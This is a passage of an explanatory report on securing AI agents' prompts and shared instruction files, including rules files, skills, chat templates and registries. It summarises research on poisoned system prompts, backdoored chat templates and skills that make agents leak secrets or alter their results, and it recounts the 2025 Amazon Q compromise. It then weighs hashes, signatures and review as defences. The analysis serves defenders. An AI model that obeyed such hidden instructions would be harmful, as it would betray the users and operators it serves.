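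The result on revisions does concern only agent files. Of these, 58% had a single commit, or saved change, which means that nobody had edited them since they were added, compared with 14% of workflows. Part of the gap is due to age, since the typical agent file was four months old and the typical workflow seventeen. Per month of existence, the median agent file had 0.4 changes and the median workflow 0.6.

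A single commit does not necessarily mean that a rules file has been neglected. Its author may have read it carefully and found nothing to change, and nobody has tampered with it since. The greater risk is that when someone removes a harmful line from a popular rules file, the copies keep it until their owners find out. The study did not look for malicious instructions, so it describes how one might spread without showing that any did.

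The evidence on permissions is weaker. After six false matches were removed by hand, Madatha's program had found explicit limits on what the agent may do in only 31 of the 6,145 agent files (0.5%), compared with 33% of workflows. Madatha calls the result indicative. Some coding tools set permissions elsewhere or offer no way to set them in these files, so an agent whose file lists no limits may still have had some. The sample is also biased, because Madatha found the repositories by searching for configuration files. Only 846 of the repositories contained an agent file.

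Madatha proposes managing these files as software components with recorded fingerprints. Approval is still hard to do well because developers often have to decide whether to trust a project before reading it. In June 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, disclosed a flaw in the software behind its Amazon Q coding assistant. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run automatically when a developer opened the project and accepted a prompt to trust it. Version 1.65.0 of the affected component fixed the flaw.

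In 2025, an attacker reached Amazon Q's users through an official update to its Visual Studio Code extension. An access token in AWS's build system had broader rights than it needed, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the build system included that code in version 1.84.0. The code was meant to call the Amazon Q agent through its command line, according to Mend.io's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-8217* (2025). Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) describes the aim as deleting users' files and cloud resources.

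AWS distributed the code to users, but a syntax error kept it from working. The company found no changes to its services or to customers' systems. It revoked the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version. Because the injected code never reached the agent, nobody knows whether the agent would have carried out the deletions.

This incident is stronger evidence than the demonstrations with tool descriptions because an outsider got hostile material into a release that customers installed. They had chosen a well-known company's product and received the attacker's code in an ordinary update. AWS credits the syntax error, not a check before release, with preventing harm in its bulletin. It also told users to update any modified copies of the extension, since withdrawing the official version would not remove the code from them.

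Skills, another kind of shared instruction, are packages that tell an agent how to do one type of task, such as preparing a spreadsheet or releasing a new version of a program. The agent loads a skill when that task comes up. Some skills include scripts as well as written directions. Anyone who reviews a skill from a public marketplace has to read both, because a skill with a harmless script can still contain text that directs the agent to misuse tools it already has. A scanner built to find malicious code could miss that text. If the marketplace updates skills automatically, a later version could also add harmful text or code that wasn't there when the skill was reviewed.

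### Files that change the answer after the model has written it

Applications also reuse wrapper files, which contain the code that builds a prompt and cleans up the model's answer. A separate settings file often controls how the wrapper works. Developers download both from places such as GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They may check the model for tampering but not these smaller files.

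Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, built a wrapper and a settings file that together altered a model's output after the model had produced it. They left the model, its training data and its prompts unchanged. They compared a clean pair of files with versions that had the trigger in the settings file alone, in the wrapper alone or split across both. All three tampered versions changed the output. A reviewer could detect the first two by inspecting a single file, but the split version was harder to detect because neither file contained the whole trigger.

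The team ran the test on fifteen deployments of open and closed language and vision-language models. Ordinary program code makes the change after the model has finished, so it would happen even if the model resisted every injected instruction. The fifteen deployments are therefore weaker evidence of generality than they sound, but they do show that the method fits many kinds of application.

The combined version changes the output only if the running application receives a secret value from outside the two shared files. Someone who only publishes the files would still need a way to get that value into a victim's system. Simpler tampering would work without the value but would be easier for a reviewer to spot.

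In the experiment, the altered wrapper changed text, such as the answer shown to a user, but did not issue tool calls. An agent's wrapper may also handle tool calls. The shop's wrapper could run at the same point as the shop's own checks on refunds. If a check ran before the wrapper, it would approve 40 euros, and the wrapper could then change the amount without that check catching it.

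## What a poisoned system prompt does to a model's answers

The effect of a poisoned system prompt depends on how closely the model follows the altered text. A tampered wrapper's effect doesn't depend on the model, because the wrapper changes the answer after the model has written it.

Guo and Cai's definition does not specify how much worse the answers become or how large the set $X$ of affected user prompts is, so an experiment has to measure both. A change that worsens nearly every answer does the most damage per day but is also the easiest to notice.

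### Changes that affect every request

An attacker who can edit a system prompt may add an instruction telling the model to behave differently. Guo and Cai also studied false examples, which pair sample questions with wrong answers, and worked examples with faulty reasoning. In the refund agent's prompt, these might be sample cases in which staff appear to have approved refunds that the policy forbids. Such examples contain no instructions, so a reviewer looking only for suspicious instructions could miss them.

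The experiments covered mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and language tasks, on ordinary and reasoning models. The attacks needed no jailbreak. They also weakened chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to work through a problem step by step. Users therefore cannot rely on careful wording to counteract a poisoned system prompt.

The results table in the first version of the paper separates strong effects from partial or absent ones but doesn't show how many answers changed. A later version adds accuracy figures for four models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It also reports that the effect persisted over 500 turns of conversation. GPT-3.5 was only weakly affected, possibly because it follows system prompts less closely in general.

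A program can check answers to mathematics and programming problems, so the damage is easy to measure. An operator could easily measure it too. For example, a shop that ran the same hundred test emails before and after a prompt change would probably notice if the agent started getting most of them wrong.

### Changes confined to chosen questions

To avoid notice, an attacker can write a system prompt that works normally except on a few questions. Pham and Le (2025) call this conditional system prompt poisoning in *PARASITE*. In their scenario, a user downloads a helpful-looking prompt from a public collection, and it makes the model answer one particular question wrongly.

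For each open model, the researchers targeted 100 trivia questions the model had answered correctly under an ordinary handwritten prompt. For each of OpenAI's two models, they targeted only ten. They then tested the poisoned prompts on new phrasings of the targeted questions and on 1,000 other questions. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

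| Model | Targeted questions, ordinary prompt | Targeted questions, poisoned prompt | Other questions, ordinary prompt | Other questions, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 54.0 | 33.4 | 73.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 96.5 | 32.7 | 85.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 100.0 | 28.2 | 52.1 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5 | 34.9 | 56.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.3 | 52.4 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.6 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 61.0 |

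Scores on the targeted questions fell by more than 60 points for three of the open models. The Llama2-7B result is harder to interpret because the model scored only 54 under the ordinary prompt, even though the questions were chosen for being answered correctly. New phrasings alone may have lowered its score.

The models also did worse on questions the attack didn't target. Llama2-13B lost 18 points on these, enough to show up in a before-and-after test. Pham and Le report a loss of about 20 points for both Llama2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen, that figure matches a comparison with no system prompt, and the loss compared with the ordinary prompt is 6 points. Pham and Le suggest that pushing a model towards a false belief on one subject also changes what it says about related ones. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept more of their accuracy on untargeted questions.

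GPT-4o-mini scored 3 points higher on other questions under the poisoned prompt, so an operator who approved prompts by average accuracy would have preferred it.

Pham and Le also tried to make models give a particular false answer, using questions about common misconceptions in subjects such as health, history and politics. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between two options, its score for agreeing with the attacker's answer was 73.0 under the poisoned prompts and 41.5 under the ordinary one. They then removed the options and let the model answer freely. They call its score of 62.2 under the poisoned prompts highly effective, but it scored 58.6 under the ordinary one. Part of the problem is that the test matched each free answer to the nearest listed option, so an unaffected model could also score well. The results are therefore weak evidence that the false belief carries over to normal conversation,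 at least for this model.

GPT-5, acting as a reviewer, flagged fewer than 7% of the poisoned prompts, compared with about 81% of the prompts from an older method that produces obvious gibberish. Having another model paraphrase a poisoned prompt helped only a little. A thorough paraphrase lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for the attacker's answer from 73.0 to 64.3 in the two-option test, but it also cut accuracy on other questions from 41.6 to 22.8 in the free-answer test.

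Pham and Le published the work at a leading computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but most of the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. Each test was a single exchange, and the study did not check whether human reviewers would spot the poisoned prompts. The models had no tools, so the worst outcome was a wrong answer.

### Why ordinary tests miss a conditional change

Suppose the refund agent's new prompt changes its behaviour only for certain requests, and let $p$ be the share of incoming emails that fall into that set $X$. One randomly chosen test email misses the set with probability $1-p$. If the shop tests $n$ emails independently, all of them miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of hitting at least one affected email is

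$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the change affects one email in a thousand, $p = 0.001$, and 500 tests have a 39% chance of including an affected email. To reach 95%, the shop needs about 3,000 tests. If it receives 2,000 emails a day, the change would affect about two customers a day in the meantime.

The result depends heavily on $p$, which the attacker chooses. The same 500 tests would almost certainly catch a change that affects one email in a hundred, but would have only a 5% chance of catching one that affects one in ten thousand. If all 500 tests pass, the shop can be 95% confident only that the share of affected emails is below about 0.6%.

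The formula assumes that the test emails are a random sample of those the agent will receive. Shops often test with old emails. If the altered instruction concerns a product that goes on sale next month, no old email mentions that product, so the chance of detection is zero however many old emails the shop tests.

It also assumes that whoever checks the results recognises a wrong answer. If checkers recognise only half of them, the effective share falls to 0.0005, and a 95% chance of detection takes about 6,000 tests. One of Pham and Le's prompts made DeepSeek-7B describe the Austrian physicist Christian Doppler as German, which many people would not question. A refund of 45 euros instead of 40 could go unnoticed just as easily unless the checker works out the right amount separately.

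### Conditional changes in agents with tools

Two 2026 studies test conditional changes in agents that can act, but they alter components close to the system prompt rather than a registry prompt itself. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the chat template, a small program packaged with many downloadable models that converts a conversation into the text format the model was trained to read. The altered templates added hidden system-level instructions only when a chosen phrase appeared in the conversation.

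Across eighteen open models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present with the poisoned template. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of normal on average when the phrase was absent or the template was clean.

The researchers then tested three of the smaller models as agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in areas such as banking and travel, the attack success rate was 61% for Mistral-8B, 69% for GPT-OSS-20B and 19% for Qwen3-8B. The rate never exceeded 0.8% unless both the altered template and the phrase were present. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Mistral-8B reached 83%. GPT-OSS-20B reached 34%, but it had chosen the attacker's tool 17% of the time even with a clean template, so only about half of the 34% is due to the tampering.

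Fogel and colleagues don't regard Qwen3-8B's lower attack success rate as a sign of safety. Whenever the attack succeeded, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction and gave it priority. When the attack failed, the model had usually either run out of room before finishing its reasoning or focused entirely on the user's task. Running out of room is accidental, but focusing on the user's task is close to what a defender would want, so their explanation may understate the model's resistance to the attack.

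The altered template is also harder to detect in tests than a poisoned system prompt. A conditional system prompt is always in the model's context, so it can affect unrelated answers, as it did with Llama2-13B. The altered template produces exactly the same text as the clean one when the phrase is absent, so testing without the phrase cannot reveal it and someone has to inspect the file.

Checking only the outcome of a task can miss an attack even when the condition is met. In one demonstration, a shopping agent bought two items from a mock online shop. In all four runs where the condition was met, the agent sent the customer's card details to an outside server and then completed the purchase as normal. A tester who checked only that the order had gone through would have passed all four runs. To catch the leak, the tester would have needed a record of the agent's tool calls or network traffic.

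Sui, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested more recent commercial models in *ElasticBack*. They put conditional instructions into skills for coding agents and ran the skills in Claude Code with four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The hidden instruction made the agent leak secrets, run unauthorised code or alter its results, and the team tested 50 skills for each aim.

On average, the agent carried out the attacker's instruction in 89% of requests that contained the activating phrase and 6% of those that did not. The models differed considerably:

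| Model | Success with the phrase | Misfires without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 96–98% | 0–2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 96–98% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82–94% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72–76% | 20–24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the hidden instruction less often when the attacker wanted it to, and more often when the attacker did not. These misfires would harm some ordinary users, but they would also make a tester more likely to find the skill. These rates apply once the phrase is in the request. The experiments don't show how often an attacker could get it into a real user's request.

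Sui and colleagues also tried to detect the skills by running them on ordinary requests with GLM-5.2, but missed 98–100% of them. This test was probably very limited, because the miss rate matches the share of skills that did not misfire in the main evaluation, which gave each skill a single ordinary request.

A broader test might have done better. When the team gave each skill twenty other tasks with the same model, the hidden instruction misfired in 12–16% of cases. If every skill misfired independently at that rate, twenty tasks would expose more than 90% of them. But some skills may misfire often and others never, so the real figure could be much lower. Varying the tasks still looks more useful than repeating similar ones. Having a separate model read the skill files also worked better than the light test, though it missed 54–78% of them.

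The studies offer some evidence that models that follow instructions well are easier to misdirect. GPT-3.5 resisted more than other models in Guo and Cai's later tests. Fogel and colleagues found higher attack success among models that scored better at following instructions, but they caution that they have not shown that one causes the other. Pham and Le's results are mixed. GPT-3.5 kept more of its accuracy on the targeted trivia questions than GPT-4o-mini, but it agreed with the attacker's chosen false answers more often, on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a capable recent model, was the hardest of the four to control, which also suggests that the pattern is not simple. An operator who upgrades the refund agent's model should therefore repeat the tests instead of assuming that the newer model is safer or more exposed.

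*Bad Memory* (2026) provides the closest evidence on standing instructions in current agents. It tested two agent systems with four models and found that hostile text already in a trusted file, such as a rules file, could influence the agent's behaviour and persist across sessions. Attack success varied substantially with the model and the attacker's goal.

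## Protecting the registry with hashes, signatures and review

Tests can miss a poisoned prompt, so the shop also needs to control which text reaches the refund agent. It can do this when someone writes to the registry or moves an alias, and when the application loads the prompt. Once the application has loaded a poisoned prompt, the shop can only limit the damage.

### Permissions, review and protected aliases

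According to CodeWall, Lilli's prompts were in the same database as its chat records, so one faulty web address exposed both. Keeping prompts in a separate store blocks that route, provided the store has its own credentials. If the shop's website has write access to the registry, an attacker could still use a flaw in the website to change the prompts. The refund application only needs to read them, so the shop can give it a read-only key.

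Salesforce applies a similar rule on its marketplace for agents. According to its *Secure Your Agentforce Prompts*, a company that installs a prompt template from a package can view and copy it but cannot modify it. Someone inside the company could still write a harmful copy, but would also have to get an agent to use it.

Permissions do not help when the person who holds them makes a mistake, turns hostile or loses a password. Requiring a second person to approve each version covers these cases if the attacker controls only one account and the reviewer can recognise a harmful text. Such texts may be hard to recognise, since GPT-5 flagged fewer than 7% of the poisoned prompts in Pham and Le's experiments. The reviewer also has to check the prompt's settings, because a LangSmith prompt can set the address to which the application sends its requests. In its entry on that flaw, OSV advises organisations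 to review and audit prompts as they would application code.

A review process can include a way to withdraw a prompt quickly. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a shared repository for public bodies in which designated organisations can block a prompt until a time-limited review ends. In a pilot, the mean time to resolve a report of harmful output was 30.5 hours with open contributions, 11.8 hours with review by maintainers and 5.6 hours with the added power to block. But the reports were synthetic and the times depend on assumptions about the workflow, so they don't show how fast a real institution would respond.

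A protected alias separates permission to write a prompt from permission to put it live. Langfuse, another platform with a prompt registry, added this feature in April 2025. Pakzad (2025), in *Protected prompt labels*, explains that once an administrator protects a label such as "production", ordinary members cannot move or delete it. Members can still write new versions. Any administrator or owner can still move the label alone, so the feature reduces the number of people who can change the live prompt but does not require a second person to approve the change.

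LangSmith has a comparable setting, but operators have to turn it on. According to LangChain's *Manage prompts*, anyone in the workspace with permission to tag prompts can move a tag by default, while "Owners only" mode limits this to the prompt's owners. LangSmith automatically makes a prompt's creator an owner, so unless the operator changes this, the creator can write a new version and put it live alone.

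Protecting one alias may also leave part of the prompt exposed. Langfuse's *How to organize, version, and test hundreds of prompts* describes how one prompt can include another by label. Suppose version 7 of the refund prompt includes a shared paragraph on consumer law by its "production" label. Anyone who can move that label can change what the refund agent reads without changing version 7 or its alias. The shop can prevent this by protecting that label as well or by including a fixed version of the paragraph.

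### Pinning a content hash in the application

SHA-256 is a common method for computing a content hash, which serves as a text's fingerprint. The hash is 256 bits long whatever the length of the text. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash.

The shop could use a hash for the refund agent as follows:

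1. After approving version 7, a programmer computes its hash and puts the value in the application's code.
2. Each time the application fetches "production", it computes the hash of the text it receives and compares the two values.
3. If they match, the application uses the text. If they differ, it alerts staff and continues with the last copy that passed the check.

This check makes the application refuse any text other than version 7, even if the attacker is a registry administrator or has edited the database directly. Without it, the application would accept a moved alias within about a minute. The saved copy in the third step prevents anyone who can move the alias from stopping all refunds.

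However, every legitimate edit requires a redeployment. A support manager who wants a friendlier greeting has to ask a programmer to change the hash and release the application again. The shop loses the quick edits by non-engineers that Databricks lists as a benefit of its registry, but every prompt change now goes through the checks that apply to code.

Requesting a prompt by hash from the registry gives weaker protection than computing the hash locally. LangSmith lets an application request a prompt by commit hash instead of by tag, so moving a tag doesn't affect the application. LangChain recommends pinning trusted external prompts. But the server still controls which text it returns. According to LangChain's *Get a commit*, if a reference has eight or more characters, the server checks both commit hashes and tags, and a matching hash takes priority. An application that doesn't verify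 the text locally has to trust the server and its database.

The hash also has to cover everything that shapes the agent's behaviour. This includes the prompt's wording, the text of any included prompts, the tool descriptions and the model settings, which MLflow lets people edit after creating a version. The application fills a gap in the template with the current refund limit, so the shop has to hash the template before the gap is filled. Someone who can raise the limit in the shop's settings can then change the agent's instructions without changing the hash.

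### Signing approved prompts

Digital signatures let the shop publish approved edits without redeploying the application. The reviewer signs the exact text with a private key. The application has the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. The application accepts any version with a valid signature and rejects the rest.

The three ways of loading a prompt lead to different outcomes for the refund agent:

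| Event | Application accepts whatever "production" points to | Application checks version 7's hash | Application checks for a reviewer's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the alias to an unreviewed version 8 | Runs version 8 | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Someone edits version 7 in the database | Runs the edited text | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Someone moves the alias to an old version that the shop approved and later withdrew | Runs the old version | Refuses it | Runs it, unless the shop has also revoked its approval |
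| A reviewer approves a friendlier greeting | Runs it within about a minute | Refuses it until the next release | Runs it within about a minute |
| A reviewer approves a harmful text | Runs it | Runs it after the next release | Runs it |
| A customer emails a hostile instruction | No protection | No protection | No protection |

The withdrawn version is a problem because its signature is still mathematically valid. To address this, the shop can have reviewers sign an expiry date along with the text, or give the application a list of withdrawn versions.

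Signing also assumes that attackers cannot get the private key or get a system that holds it to sign for them. A registry that automatically signs everything it stores will sign an attacker's prompt too. In the 2025 Amazon Q incident, the build system put the attacker's code into the official release, so a signature added by that system would have covered that code.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved this exact text. The text may still be unsafe, because an authorised insider can sign a harmful prompt, and an honest reviewer can sign one without noticing what it does. The hostile email never passes through the registry, so the shop's check on the prompt doesn't cover it.

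Signing the prompt also does not protect the model's reply on its way back to the application. To protect the reply, *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) places a gateway in front of the model and a small program beside the agent. The gateway signs the parts of the reply that lead to actions, and the program checks them before the agent acts. If a relay between the two changes a 40-euro refund to 400 euros, the program detects the change. A hostile proxy could have made this kind of change in the AgentSmith case. However, if a poisoned prompt leads the model itself to request 400 euros, the gateway will sign that request too.

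### Logs, tests, monitoring and rollback

An append-only log helps the shop find out who changed a prompt and when. To make tampering with the log detectable, each entry can include a hash that depends on the entry before it. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $H$ the hash function and $\|$ means joining two texts, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

Deleting or altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the shop has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

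Langfuse's audit log records the user or API key behind each change and the full state before and after it. Like any registry record, it can attribute an attacker's change to the employee whose password they stole, and it can miss edits made directly to the database.

The log is useful only if someone looks at it, and automatic alerts can help. LangSmith can send an alert whenever someone commits a new version, but LangChain's documentation shows that a person committing through the API can skip it, so an attacker with that access could too. Langfuse signs its alerts so that the recipient can check that they are genuine, but the signature doesn't cover the prompt that the application later loads.

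Before moving the alias, the shop can run the new version on a set of test emails and block it if the scores drop. This catches broad damage but can easily miss a change that takes effect only under certain conditions. The shop should also record the hash of the text it tested, since someone could otherwise swap the text between the test and the release.

After the release, Langfuse can link each answer to the prompt version that produced it and compare cost, speed and evaluation scores between versions. The shop could track average refunds in the same way and investigate if they rise under version 8. This assumes that each version number always refers to the same text. If someone edits version 7 in the database, the bad refunds are mixed with version 7's earlier ones, and a comparison between versions could miss them.

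Rollback, which means pointing the alias at an earlier version, limits the damage once someone has noticed it. LangSmith keeps a history of which versions each environment has used, but staff still have to know which earlier version was sound. Rollback does not recover money already paid out or remove anything the agent has saved to memory.

Stricter protection can also slow recovery. If only two managers can move the protected alias, one of them has to be available during an incident. An application with a pinned hash needs another release before it can run an older prompt.

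### Madatha's control plane

Alongside the survey of public repositories, Madatha proposes Rel(AI)Build, a system that combines several of the controls above and manages coding agents' instructions much as package managers handle software components.

Rel(AI)Build stores a SHA-256 hash for each agent definition in its registry. When a developer installs a definition, the program recomputes the hash and stops if the values differ. Otherwise, it lists the installed items and their origins in a lockfile. It stamps this file with an HMAC, a hash that also depends on a secret key. Unlike a digital signature, an HMAC is created and checked with the same key, so anyone who can check one can also forge one.

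By default, Rel(AI)Build derives the key from the lockfile's location on the developer's machine. Madatha acknowledges that other programs running under the same user account could obtain this key and use it to stamp a lockfile they had altered. The default therefore detects accidental damage, such as a badly merged file, but not deliberate tampering by such a program. This gap is especially serious for coding agents, which usually run commands as the developer who started them, because an agent taken over by injected instructions could tamper with the lockfile in the same way. Madatha says an organisation could use its own signing key instead, but Rel(AI)Build does not support this yet.

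Another proposed lockfile, from *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), has no secret key. It protects its list of skills with a plain SHA-256 hash in the same file. The paper describes this as tamper detection, and it would catch a careless edit, but someone who deliberately changes the list can compute a new hash.

Rel(AI)Build also keeps an audit log, which Madatha calls hash-chained. In the published pseudocode, however, each line's hash covers only that line's content, so the check would not detect a deleted line or one that someone had altered and rehashed. The actual program may do more than the pseudocode shows, but the paper's description does not support the claim that the log is chained.

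Madatha tested the system on 237 agent definitions. In ten cases, a file was changed after the system had recorded its hash, and the installer stopped all ten. Editing the lockfile produced a warning the next time the program read it. Madatha says these tests confirm only that a hash check detects a changed hash, and do not show how well the system works in the field. The tests left out the harder cases, in which an attacker replaces both the file and its recorded hash or forges the stamp.

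Rel(AI)Build has a separate measure of how far a prompt has drifted from its last reviewed version. It divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number in both combined, and a score of 0.80 or more counts as low risk. Suppose a prompt has 100 distinct words and someone changes its only "never" to "always", a word not used elsewhere in it. The score is 99/101, or 0.98, so reversing a rule counts as low risk. An attacker could instead add up to 25 new words without changing the rating, and rearranging the existing words would not change the score. The measure is meant for larger rewrites, according to Madatha, who has not calibrated the thresholds against changes in behaviour. A reviewer who compares the two versions line by line would at least see the altered word.

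### Authenticated prompts inside the context window

Some proposals extend the check to the context window. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework by contributors from companies including AWS, Google and Meta. Its "authenticated prompts" are pieces of input that each carry a short hash computed from details such as their origin and content. The application can reject a piece whose hash no longer matches and can use the hashes to reconstruct what the model received.

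In the published examples, the user's request and the tool results have hashes but the system prompt does not, so the mechanism as shown would not detect a changed registry prompt. In one example, a batch of emails contains a hostile instruction. The batch has a hash like any other input, which can show that the emails have not changed since the application tagged them, but the instruction was already there. The model rejects the instruction because of separate security rules written into its context.

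Neelou and colleagues report no experiments in which anyone attacked A2AS's authenticated prompts, so no attack success rate has been measured. Their roadmap leaves benchmarks of context protection to later research. They compare authenticated prompts to HMAC but do not explain who would hold the secret key.

A similar proposal, *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025), has been tested. It wraps each part of the context in a signed label that marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a security gateway rejects forged labels before they reach the model. Across 300 test cases with models from two providers, the number of successful injections fell from 260 to 0. Creating and checking the labels took 0.224 seconds in total.

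The signatures account for only part of this result. They stop an attacker from forging a "trusted" label, but the model still has to obey the labels, and in the tests it did so because of instructions in the prompt. Peh expects future models to need special training for this. The tests covered explicit commands and fake labels but not indirect injection through retrieved documents. Peh also assumes that the application adding the labels is sound. If the refund application fetched a poisoned prompt and labelled it "trusted", the attacker's text would have a valid signature. The application therefore has to check the reviewer's signature on a prompt before adding the label.

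Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, also track how one instruction leads to another. When an agent turns a user's request into smaller tasks, each new instruction carries signatures linking it to the previous one and to the original request. Permissions can only shrink along the way. They also use a true hash chain to record what the agent did:

$$H_{n+1} = \mathrm{SHA256}(H_n \,\|\, \sigma \,\|\, r),$$

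where $\sigma$ is the signature on the request that authorised a step and $r$ is the result. Someone who later inserts a false result breaks the chain. But if the refund agent makes an authorised request to read an email, the email becomes $r$ and enters the chain normally, whatever it contains.

Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection and no false positives across six attack categories. They give one representative attack for each category and leave the full evaluation details to appendices promised on acceptance, so readers cannot judge how demanding the tests were. Rajagopalan and Rao assume that nobody has compromised the system's central registry of agents. The system enforces whatever policy the operator writes, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot ensure the policy is complete or correct.

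### Adoption and failures in practice

The prompt registries from MLflow, LangSmith and Langfuse all provide version histories, movable aliases and rollback. Stronger controls are less widely available. As of September 2026, Langfuse offers protected labels only on its Enterprise plan, its self-hosted Enterprise Edition and its Pro plan with a paid add-on. Audit logs require one of the two Enterprise options. A small team on a cheaper plan can therefore change its live prompt by moving a label but cannot protect that label.

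*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends more safeguards than the products provide. It advises skill authors to sign their skills and users to pin specific versions. It also recommends monitoring skills for unexpected tool calls even after they pass review. Signing and pinning come from ordinary software security, but the survey does not measure how well any of these proposals work for prompts.

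There seems to be no public count of how many operators pin or sign their prompts, and no field study of whether doing so prevents attacks. There is also no clear public case of a hash or signature check stopping an attack on a registry prompt, or of an attacker getting past one. In the best-documented failure, someone bypassed xAI's review process in May 2025 and changed Grok's live prompt. xAI has not explained how, so other operators cannot tell whether a protected alias or a required signature would have stopped the change.

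## Instructions that arrive while the agent is running

A pinned hash or a reviewer's signature protects the text the shop wrote, but the refund agent also has to read text that customers wrote. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agent failures, points out that agents routinely read web pages, emails and database records, and that a model may mistake text in any of them for an instruction. People can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but if an agent with access to a payment system makes the same mistake, it may make a payment that is hard to reverse.

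### From reading to acting

Suppose a customer's email asks where a parcel is but also contains a hostile instruction to issue a refund. The email is added to the context window alongside the system prompt. The model then outputs an order lookup if it follows the system prompt, or a refund call if it follows the hostile instruction.

The application receives the refund call in the usual format, a tool name with an order number and an amount. The call does not show which sentence led the model to write it. Unless the application has another check, it pays the refund, adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again.

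The email stays in the context, so the model reads the hostile text again before each later choice. In a task with ten steps, the text has ten chances to affect a tool call, although a model that has ignored it once probably tends to keep ignoring it. One successful injection can also affect the rest of the task, because the result of the wrong call enters the context and the model may rely on it later.

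Hostile text can also arrive partway through a task. The model reads the customer's delivery note, for example, only after looking up the order. A shop that inspects incoming emails but not tool results would miss hostile text in the note.

An attack causes harm only if the agent reads the text ($R$), the model follows it ($F$) and the application carries out the resulting call ($A$):

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(R) \times P(F \mid R) \times P(A \mid R, F).$$

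Most tests measure only the middle factor, because researchers give the hostile text directly to the model and record what it does. An attacker who emails the refund agent can expect the first factor to be close to one, but one who plants text on an obscure web page may wait a long time for any agent to read it. The shop has the most control over the last factor, because it can limit what the agent may do.

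Dong and colleagues assume an attacker who can influence a document or memo that the agent reads, and work out roughly what the agent does and which values its tools accept. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or to the shop's software. Details about the agent and its tools are often in product documentation, or the attacker can infer them by watching the application run. For example, anyone who has received a refund from the shop could guess that the refund tool takes an order number and an amount.

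### Wrong tool, wrong values or wrong report

The parcel email makes the agent use the wrong tool, so it issues a refund when the customer's question required only a lookup. This is the easiest kind of interference to spot, because the log shows a refund that nobody had reason to make. It also requires the agent to have a suitable tool, so the same email could not cause a refund if the agent could only look up orders.

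An attacker can instead change the values passed to a tool without changing which tool the agent calls. For example, the agent might issue a refund that a customer is owed, but for the wrong amount or to the wrong destination. A log that lists only tool names would look normal.

Dong and colleagues tested this kind of attack. The models wrote the product offer that the task called for, and the attack succeeded if they included protected profile fields in it. In the 60 calls that disclosed anything, the models copied 195 protected values, an average of 3.25 out of four per call. A model could disclose the data without mentioning it in its reply, so a user whose screen hides the values of tool calls would see nothing wrong.

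In that experiment, the hostile memo's claim that the task required the protected fields was close to an instruction. But false data can change the values in a call without any instruction. Suppose a customer returns one lamp, worth 40 euros, and writes in an email that the parcel contains two. If the refund agent takes the quantity from the email, it pays 80 euros while following the shop's instructions exactly. The email contains nothing addressed to a machine, and a human clerk could make the same mistake.

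Strictly speaking, this is fraud rather than prompt injection, because the model follows no unauthorised instruction. But it uses the same route and ends in the same kind of tool call. A model that ignored every instruction in an email would still pay the 80 euros, and a filter that looks for commands would find none. To prevent this, the shop has to take the quantity from a source the customer cannot write to, such as its warehouse's record of returned items.

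An attack may also change only what the agent tells its user. Suppose a manager asks the refund agent to summarise the month's complaints about a supplier, and text in one of the documents leads it to leave out the most serious complaints. The agent makes no improper tool call, so the log shows nothing unusual, and the manager would notice only by comparing the summary with the documents. The harm comes later, if the manager relies on the summary and renews the supplier's contract.

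A misleading reply can also hide a wrong action, because a user who reads that all went well has no reason to look at the log.

### Early benchmarks

In 2024, Zhan and colleagues introduced InjecAgent, one of the first benchmarks for indirect injection in agents with tools. Syed and colleagues report that it tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases. Attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against a GPT-4 agent using ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The rate rose when the testers reinforced the injected instruction, so a benchmark with only one weak phrasing would have made the same agent look safer.

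AgentDojo, a dynamic benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, appeared the same year. Researchers can add new tasks, attacks and defences to it to keep up with attackers, which InjecAgent's fixed list does not allow.

Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, drops two of the company's older injection tests because recent models scored almost perfectly on them.

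### The public competitions of 2025 and 2026

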